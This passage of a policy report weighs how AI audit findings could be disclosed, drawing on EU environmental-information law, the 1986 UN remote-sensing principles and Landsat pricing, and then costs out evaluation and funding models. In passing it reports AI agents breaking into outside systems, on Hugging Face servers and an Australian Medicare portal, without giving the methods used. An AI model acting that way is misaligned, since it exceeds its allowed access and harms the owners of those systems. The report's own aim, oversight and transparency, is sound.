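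The emissions rule would also need a new definition, because an agent's break-in at a hospital is not environmental information, though a data centre's use of water and electricity may be. A law for AI could instead deny commercial confidentiality to any information about what a system has done, or can foreseeably do, to people outside the company. That would cover the commands that OpenAI's agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, and the results of cyber tests on a model already on sale. In line with the 2016 rulings, it would not cover everything with some link to those effects, so a developer could still keep its training methods secret. Some cases would be hard to decide, such as the estimate of computing power that Anthropic showed METR for Claude Opus 4.

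The greatest difference from the glyphosate studies is that AI audit findings can be dangerous in themselves. A competitor might misuse a rabbit study to get its own product approved, but nobody can use it to make glyphosate more poisonous. Automatically disclosing everything related to an AI system's effects, including attack transcripts, would therefore be reckless.

The presumption in favour of disclosure in EU law overrides commercial confidentiality but not the exception for public security. A similar rule for AI would let an authority withhold the steps of an attack, but not the fact that the model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, unless that figure was itself a security risk. Developers would have a reason to describe trade secrets as security risks, so an independent body would have to check those claims, as the courts checked EFSA's.

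As with requests under Regulation 1049/2001, a hospital could not use a right open to everyone to obtain information that attackers should not see. Victims would still need a separate, confidential way to obtain the records of what happened on their own systems.

Speed also matters more for AI. Glyphosate was still on sale when Tweedale won his case almost five years after his request, but few AI models stay in use that long. Publication by default, as in the 2019 reform, therefore suits AI better than requests and lawsuits. Developers run tests constantly, so a register would have to be selective. It could cover outside audits and the risk evaluations that a developer relies on for a release or for risky internal use.

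Under Article 5 of the Convention, if there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, a public authority must immediately give the people who may be affected any information it holds that could help them prevent or reduce the harm, even if they haven't asked for it. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers contains no such duty to warn victims. Under a similar duty, an AI Office that learned of an agent exploiting a flaw in a hospital records system would have to warn every hospital it knew to be at risk, including those unaware of the threat.

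## The 1986 United Nations rule on satellite data about other states

Under Principle XII of the UN General Assembly's *Principles Relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* (1986), a state observed from space "shall have access" to data about its territory "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". This rule is closer than the Aarhus Convention to what Australia needed after the Medicare breach, because it covers information that one country's technology collects about another. However, it lacks the Convention's procedure for challenging refusals.

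### Raw signals, images and forecasts

The resolution distinguishes three kinds of material. Primary data are the raw data that a satellite's sensors collect and send to the ground. Processed data are primary data that have been processed to make them usable. Analysed information comes from interpreting processed data together with knowledge from other sources.

Suppose an American satellite passes over Kenya, and the US government uses its images to predict Kenya's maize harvest. Kenya's entitlement depends on what it asks for:

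| Material | In this example | Kenya's entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Primary data | The satellite's raw signals | Access as soon as they exist |
| Processed data | An image corrected for distortion | Access as soon as it exists |
| Analysed information | The harvest forecast | Access if the forecast is "available" and a state involved in remote sensing holds it |

The same equal terms and reasonable cost apply to all three. For analysed information, the resolution adds that states should take particular account of the needs of developing countries. But it doesn't define "available", so the US government could argue that an internal forecast isn't available. If a grain trader bought the image and made its own forecast, Kenya would have no claim to that forecast.

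This gap has become more important. *Time for Improvement* (Kaiser, 2016) argues that analysed information now matters more than primary data, and that much of it comes from companies that operate no satellites.

The principles also cover only observation meant to improve natural resource management, land use or environmental protection, so Kenya could not use them to request spy satellite pictures of its army bases.

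Two other principles require states to share information without waiting for a request. Under Principle X, a state that has information that could avert harm to the natural environment must disclose it to the states concerned. Under Principle XI, a state that has data that may be useful to a country facing a natural disaster must send the data to that country as promptly as possible.

### What observed states gave up

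Many developing and socialist countries had wanted much more than access. They feared that foreign satellites would survey their territory without limit, according to a paper for the UN's space law subcommittee published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA, 2005). One worry was that a mining company with satellite images might know more about a country's minerals than the government selling the mining rights.

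In 1974 Argentina and Brazil proposed a treaty that would have barred states from surveying another state's natural resources from space without its consent. The Soviet Union later suggested that no one should distribute images showing details smaller than 50 metres without the observed state's approval. Landsats 7, 8 and 9, the most recent American land-observing satellites, have a resolution of 30 metres, so most of their images would have needed approval. The United States wanted no such restrictions.

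A right of consent would have been difficult to enforce. Satellites had been crossing other countries without protest since Sputnik in 1957 (Harrington, 2016, *The Relationship between the Remote Sensing Principles and Customary International Law*), and most governments could not have stopped them.

*Current Status and Recent Developments of Non-Discriminatory Principle* (Fukunaga, 2010) traces the compromise through successive drafts. In 1977 the negotiators had agreed that observed states should have access on reasonable terms, but they left many details unresolved, including whether an observed state should receive data about itself "no later than any third State". By 1985 they had deliberately dropped the question of distribution to third states, and the UN General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 3 December 1986. The United States could therefore sell images of Kenya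 to Kenya's neighbours, or to a mining company, without asking Kenya. Fukunaga quotes the legal scholar Nathan Goldman's judgment that the Third World "lost on prior consent, but won on access to data".

Harrington considers Principle XII the only substantial new benefit that the principles gave to observed states. But it required little of the United States, because US law had since 1984 required the operator of Landsat to offer its basic data to all users on equal terms.

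### What Landsat images cost

Equal terms did not make the images affordable. Normand (2021) gives the history of their prices in *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*, a report for the US Congress, as do Zhu, Wulder and colleagues in *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

| Period | Operator | Typical price of one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1978 | US government | $20 |
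| 1979–1982 | US government | $200 |
| 1983–1998 | US government, then the private company EOSAT | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| 1999–2008 | US government (Landsat 7) | $600 |
| Since October 2008 | US government | Free |

At EOSAT's highest price of $4,400 per image, a country that needed 40 images to cover its territory would have paid $176,000 for a single survey, compared with $800 at the original price. EOSAT charged a foreign ministry and an oil company the same price, but the oil company could more easily afford it.

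Private ownership only partly explains the higher prices. The US government had already raised prices sharply before EOSAT took over, partly to recover its costs and partly to prepare customers for commercial rates. The later images were also more detailed. But EOSAT's contract let it set its own prices, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment.

In 1992 Congress found that the cost of Landsat data had impeded scientific and public uses, and it changed its policy to limit the price of basic Landsat 7 data to the cost of fulfilling a user's request. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the archive, and its *NLI Fees and Landsat Data Products* explains that the agency may charge for producing and distributing a copy but not for building or launching the satellite. The EU's highest court later set a similar limit in the East Sussex case.

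Even under this rule, a Landsat 7 image cost $600. After USGS automated the work and put the images online, supplying one cost about 10 cents, less than collecting a fee would have cost. A rule that limits charges to the cost of supply therefore does little to keep prices low for users if the supplier's methods are expensive.

Use of Landsat images rose once they were free. In the best years after 1999, customers bought perhaps 25,000 images a year, according to USGS. They downloaded nearly a million in 2009 and about 20 times that number in 2017. Between 1986 and 1999, scientists published fewer than 400 papers a year that mentioned Landsat, but in 2017 they published almost 1,600.

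Zhu and colleagues, who sit on Landsat's science team and were arguing against new fees, accept that faster internet connections and better processing explain some of the increase. The early figures are also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues say that sales never exceeded 3,000 images a month before 2008, but USGS's *Annual Landsat Data Distribution with Cost per Scene from 1972 to 2007* gives a peak of about 250,000 images in 1976. USGS includes photographic film, which may account for the difference. If the USGS figure is right, images at $20 sold far better than later ones at $600, which also suggests that price mattered.

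The US government made the images free for domestic reasons. Most buyers were federal agencies, or researchers and contractors spending federal money, so the government was largely paying itself. Observed states benefited but gained no right to free images. Scientific American's *U.S. Government Considers Charging for Popular Earth-Observation Data* reported that the government considered charging again in 2018. The government's advisers recommended against fees the following year. If it had reintroduced fees, Principle XII would have entitled Kenya only to a reasonable price.

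### Private satellites and security limits

Landsat images are too coarse for many purposes, and private companies sell more detailed ones. The 1992 law lets these companies choose their customers and charge them different prices, but it also requires them to supply data to the governments of the countries they observe. The US government writes this duty into their licences. Under the *Standard license conditions for all tiers* in the 2025 Code of Federal Regulations, a company must offer a government "unenhanced data" about its territory on request, "without delay and on reasonable terms and conditions".

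This condition is narrower than Principle XII because it covers only unenhanced data, not analysed information, and does not require non-discriminatory access. A company could probably charge Kenya more than it charges a mining firm, as long as Kenya's price was reasonable in itself. Canada's law similarly requires operators to make raw data and basic products available to the observed government within a reasonable time and on reasonable terms.

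The American duty also does not apply where US law or the licence forbids the sale. The government can restrict the collection or sale of images for reasons of national security, foreign policy or international obligations, a power known as shutter control. Other countries have their own limits:

- Canada's rules have exceptions for national security and foreign affairs.
- India's policy of 2001 required officials to screen images with a resolution of 5.8 metres or finer and exclude sensitive areas.
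- Germany's law of 2007 restricts the distribution of high-resolution data. A lawyer at the German space agency thought it was not an obvious place to add a right of access for observed states.

These rules have legitimate uses, since a detailed, recent image can show an enemy where troops are. But the observing state decides when to apply them, and an observed state can lose access to images of its own territory because of another government's foreign policy.

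### Whether a state can enforce the principle

No state appears to have enforced Principle XII before a court or tribunal. Neither Fukunaga's survey of national practice nor Harrington's review mentions an attempt, although governments may have complained to each other in private. Fukunaga found no state that openly opposed the principle.

A state that tried would face two obstacles. General Assembly resolutions like this one are non-binding recommendations, as Kaiser notes, even when they say "shall". The resolution also creates no tribunal and refers disputes to "the established procedures for the peaceful settlement of disputes". The International Court of Justice could hear a case only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

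A non-binding rule can become binding as customary international law if states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. Harrington argues this has happened with Principle XI. Since 2000, more than a dozen countries have committed satellites to an arrangement that gives free data to countries hit by disasters, and countries have used it hundreds of times. She thinks it is arguable that the principles as a whole have become custom, but advises caution.

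The evidence that states treat Principle XII as a legal obligation is mixed. The American and Canadian licensing rules suggest that these governments take it seriously, but the rules contain security exceptions that the principle does not. The free release of Landsat images proves little, since the United States had other reasons for it. Fukunaga found that recent policies used "non-discriminatory" to mean open to users in general, with little reference to observed states. Those states usually benefit from open policies, but a government can withdraw a policy more easily than a legal right of access.

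### Applying the principle to an AI breach

The works on space law above do not make the comparison with AI audits, so what follows is this report's own.

Kenya may ask for satellite data about the territory within its borders. After a break-in by an AI agent, the right to ask for data could depend instead on who owns the computer system. Australia would then be entitled to the commands that OpenAI's agent ran on the Medicare portal, because the portal is an Australian government system.

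A right that belonged only to states would give Hugging Face nothing. It is a company based in the same country as OpenAI, so there was no obvious foreign government to claim the records for it. The agents also opened datasets belonging to customers, who may have been in other countries. A rule for AI would have to give the right to whoever owns the affected system or data, whether a state, a company or a hospital.

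Ownership does not help decide who should see test results that show what a model could do. An evaluator can separate the record of an attack on Australia from the record of an attack on Hugging Face. But if a test shows that a model can break into a widely used hospital records system, the finding has no separate Kenyan and Australian parts. Every country that uses the software is affected, so equal terms would mean telling all of them, despite the risk of misuse. Principle XII is therefore a better model for sharing records of past breaches than for sharing evaluations.

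A state whose computer systems an agent has entered also has a stronger claim than a state observed from orbit. Observation from space is lawful, and in 1986 the observed states, which had little power to enforce a right of consent, accepted access to the data instead. But most countries already prohibit entering a computer system without permission, so Australia need not give up its objection to the intrusion in exchange for the logs.

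However, Australia could not have requested the logs during the 84 days when it did not know about the breach. Principle XIII gives observed states a right to consultations on request, and Harrington sees the same problem there, because a state may not know about the satellite. Principle XI is a better model because it requires whoever has useful information to send it without being asked.

The cost of supply is a harder problem. A satellite image of Kenya contains little information about other countries, and anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing. Supplying 1,000 Landsat images costs about $100. An agent's transcript can combine facts about the victim's network with the developer's test methods and information about other victims, so it may need redacting first. If a reviewer needed two hours to redact each transcript and cost $100 an hour, 1,000 transcripts would cost $200,000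 to supply. A charge that high might comply with a rule based on the cost of supply and still deter most victims.

Much of that work may be unnecessary if the developer first supplies only the commands run on the victim's own system. Developers could also record which outside system each command reached, so that software could extract one victim's records. Automation helped cut the cost of a Landsat image from hundreds of dollars to cents, but software is probably less reliable at recognising trade secrets in free text.

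The licence condition may be the most useful part of the satellite system for AI. The US government can enforce it against a company in California, where Australia's parliament has little power. A similar condition could require AI developers to give any foreign government, company or hospital the records of what their agents did on its systems. This would depend on Washington's willingness to enforce the condition. The American restrictions on Mythos 5 show how easily security could become a reason for refusal, so any security exception would need to be narrow.

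## What access costs and who pays

The rules on environmental and satellite data limit what a supplier may charge for handing over information. For AI audits, handing over the findings is likely to be the cheapest step. Someone first has to carry out the audit and prepare the findings for release, and the recipient then needs skilled people and computing power to make sense of them.

| Cost | What it includes | Public evidence of its size | Does each extra recipient add to it? |
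|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the audit | Evaluators' pay, computing, the developer's staff time | About $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face investigation | No |
| Preparing the findings | Redaction, summaries, translation | Apparently none | Only if recipients get different versions |
| Supplying them | Copying, or vetting recipients and running a secure room | Almost nothing for a public file | Yes, if recipients need vetting |
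| Using them | Analysts, computing, secure storage | Perhaps a similar $400,000 for anyone analysing the same transcripts | Yes, unless recipients share the work |

### What each step costs

Evaluators rarely publish the price of a single audit, but computing may well cost more than staff. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks. Even at $10,000 per person per week, their labor would cost $60,000, excluding planning and writing up the results.

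The developer's staff also have to supervise evaluators, answer questions and find documents. Longer evaluations take up more staff time and can interfere with release schedules (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Standard contracts and a staff member assigned to the evaluators would make longer tests cheaper.

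Budgets for whole organisations are easier to find. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors may pay this over several years, and much of it will fund research. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) is a better guide to the cost of regular auditing. It estimates that each main line of work, including regular risk assessments of the industry, could use about $5 million in 2026.

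Britain allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025), the department that runs AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. If that covers the same four years, AISI will have an average of £90 million a year.

CAISI's funding of $10 million a year has not grown since the 2024 fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.

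Nobody seems to have published the cost of redacting an audit report. Redaction can take considerable work because lawyers, researchers and security staff may all need to read the same passages. Usually only the developer knows how long this took, so if it could charge for redaction, someone would have to check the bill.

Supplying a public file, such as a Landsat image today, costs almost nothing. Confidential copies cost more because someone has to check who the recipients are and agree terms with them, and the recipients then have to keep the material safe. METR (2026) worked with security consultants to investigate the two incidents on its own systems, and a small health ministry might not be able to afford such help.

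### Who pays the evaluator

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that Illinois requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an audit. The developer presumably chooses the auditor and pays the fee. This puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and funding for audits grows with the industry. But an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and setting their fees. In either case, victims are not parties to the contract, so they have no right to the report unless the law gives them one.

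METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR was previously open to donations from individual employees, but it excluded senior decision-makers and kept the total below half of its funding, among other limits, as its founder explained (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*).

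METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models. When METR uses the tokens to test the developer's own model, this is hard to object to, since METR would otherwise have to spend its donors' money on the company it is examining. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, so a developer that stopped supplying them after a harsh report would make that work more expensive. METR could publish the value of the tokens each company gives it, so that readers could judge how much it would lose.

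Auditors who refuse a developer's money can still lose their independence in other ways. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor, who calls seating auditors among a developer's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors may find it harder to criticise people who have become friends.

METR gets most of its income from philanthropy, and because it has many donors, no single one can easily dictate a conclusion. Philanthropists also fund work that a regulator might be expected to pay for. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It describes a $500,000 grant for evaluations of whether models manipulate people, which the non-profit FAR.AI is developing for a consortium that serves the AI Office. Such grants are useful, but donors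 choose the subjects. A hospital that needs someone to read an agent's logs this week cannot wait for a funding round, and donors may care more about catastrophic risks than about the hospital's scheduling system.

Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on developers or donors for money, but they are exposed to politics. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April it had removed CAISI's new head after four days. AISI has had more freedom, although its parent department must also use AI to promote economic growth. Public institutes answer first to their own governments, so people in other countries see only what those governments decide to share.

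A levy would make all large developers pay into a common fund, from which a public body would hire or choose the evaluators. No developer could then withhold the fee because it disliked a finding. The federal agency that examines America's national banks funds itself with fees on those banks. Under the DSA, the EU charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision. An AI developer that was losing money would pay nothing under that formula, so a levy on revenue would work better. At 0.1%, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget.

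A levy has its own risks. A regulator that depends on a handful of large payers may not want to drive one of them away. Foreign victims would also get nothing from the fund unless the law set some of it aside for them.

The last option is to charge the readers. An evaluator paid by hospitals and insurers would have little reason to please developers, but it would have to stop its customers from passing the report on. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began charging the companies they rated instead. According to one common account, they switched partly because photocopiers had made ratings easy to share. Charging readers also excludes anyone who cannot pay, and members of the public would rarely pay for a report on a risk they shared with millions of others.

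### An illustrative example

As an example with invented figures, suppose an evaluator has audited a model that can break into hospital record systems. Redacting the report and its supporting transcripts takes 500 hours and, at $100 an hour, costs $50,000. Vetting each recipient and sending them the files securely costs another $200. The evaluator divides the redaction cost equally among the recipients.

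A state can give the files to its own staff if it has a testing institute. Otherwise it spends an extra $75,000 to hire three specialists for a month at $15,000 each and to buy $30,000 of computing.

| Number of recipients | Share of redaction | Supply | Charge for each recipient | Total for a state without an institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $200 | $50,200 | $125,200 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $200 | $5,200 | $80,200 |
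| 1,000 | $50 | $200 | $250 | $75,250 |
| Free publication | $0 | $0 | $0 | $75,000 |

The charge depends mostly on how many others ask, which nobody knows in advance. If the first state to ask paid the full $50,200 and later ones paid only $200, every state would have a reason to wait for another to go first. It would be better to treat redaction as part of the cost of the audit and charge recipients only for supplying the findings. The EU's highest court did not mention redaction when it ruled on charges for environmental information, so a law on AI findings would need to specify who pays for it.

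Publishing the findings freely costs the evaluator about $50,000 in total, compared with $250,000 to vet a thousand recipients for controlled access. However, attackers could read the published version, so it would have to leave out more. A sensible compromise would be to publish everything that is safe and vet only the few recipients who need the rest.

The charge for the files matters much less to the state without an institute once many others share it. With a thousand recipients, making the files free would reduce the state's costs by only 0.3%. The $30,000 estimate for computing may also be too low, given how much METR and Redwood used on the Hugging Face transcripts, and a higher figure would make that percentage even smaller.

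### How much equal terms are worth without capacity

The example supports the claim that equal terms of access are of little use to a recipient without experts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo was talking about auditors inside a developer, but a ministry that received a million lines of transcript would have the same problem. A right to findings should therefore include a right to ask questions about them.

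Recipients need less capacity to use some kinds of findings. Any competent network administrator can act on a list of credentials to replace. A hospital can follow an instruction to take a server offline without understanding how the model found the flaw. Capacity matters most for using primary data and for checking whether an evaluator's conclusions are right.

A state that lacks the expertise to analyse the transcripts can also take them to a university or an institute abroad, but only if the terms of access let it show them to an adviser. If a developer offered every government the same files on condition that only each government's own officials read them, the offer would mainly benefit Britain and the United States. Lack of expertise is therefore a reason to help recipients and let them share the material with advisers, and a poor reason to withhold it.

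### Subsidised access and shared expertise

Free or cheap use of models is the oldest proposed remedy. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the cost of thorough research kept some researchers out. Some developers responded by offering subsidised access, but they decided who got it, so they could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed little commercial threat. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that developers subsidise researchers' access and that policymakers set up a programme run by an independent intermediary.

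The first recommendation has made more progress. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, although each developer sets the selection criteria. The closest equivalent to the second is the DSA's procedure for vetting researchers, which does not cover frontier models in general.

In the largest recent subsidy, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than three times AISI's planned yearly budget before the October increase, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. Britain is rich, and smaller states have less to offer a developer in return. A fixed allowance for every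 qualifying public body would be fairer, and developers would find it harder to withdraw after an awkward finding.

Analysts are scarce, and credits do not pay for them. A state with the money for three specialists might still not find them. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Barnes says METR has to compete directly with the developers for staff.

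Sharing analysts would help with this. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If the unit also helped victims, a British hospital could ask it to read the logs. Shared tools save specialists' time too. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, for anyone to use, and at least one government unit uses it.

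AISI also has a £5 million fund that offers researchers anywhere in the world grants of up to £200,000, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. That is enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. The grants pay for research on making AI safer, so a state could not use them to get urgent help with a transcript.

Neighbouring states could also set up a joint institute. Ten governments paying $1 million each would match CAISI's current budget, and if they split the $75,000 analysis in the example, each would pay $7,500. The institute would have to persuade developers to cooperate, and developers might worry that any of the ten governments could leak the material. To reassure them, the institute could keep the transcripts itself and send its members only the conclusions and advice. The members would then have to trust the institute's analysts,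 though they would have appointed those analysts themselves.

Translated summaries are the cheapest remedy. At 15 cents a word, translating a 3,000-word summary costs $450 per language, or $4,500 for ten languages. The evaluator could include this in the cost of the audit. For a hospital administrator who reads no English, a translation may be worth more than free access to the transcripts, if the original summary says which systems are at risk and what to do about it.
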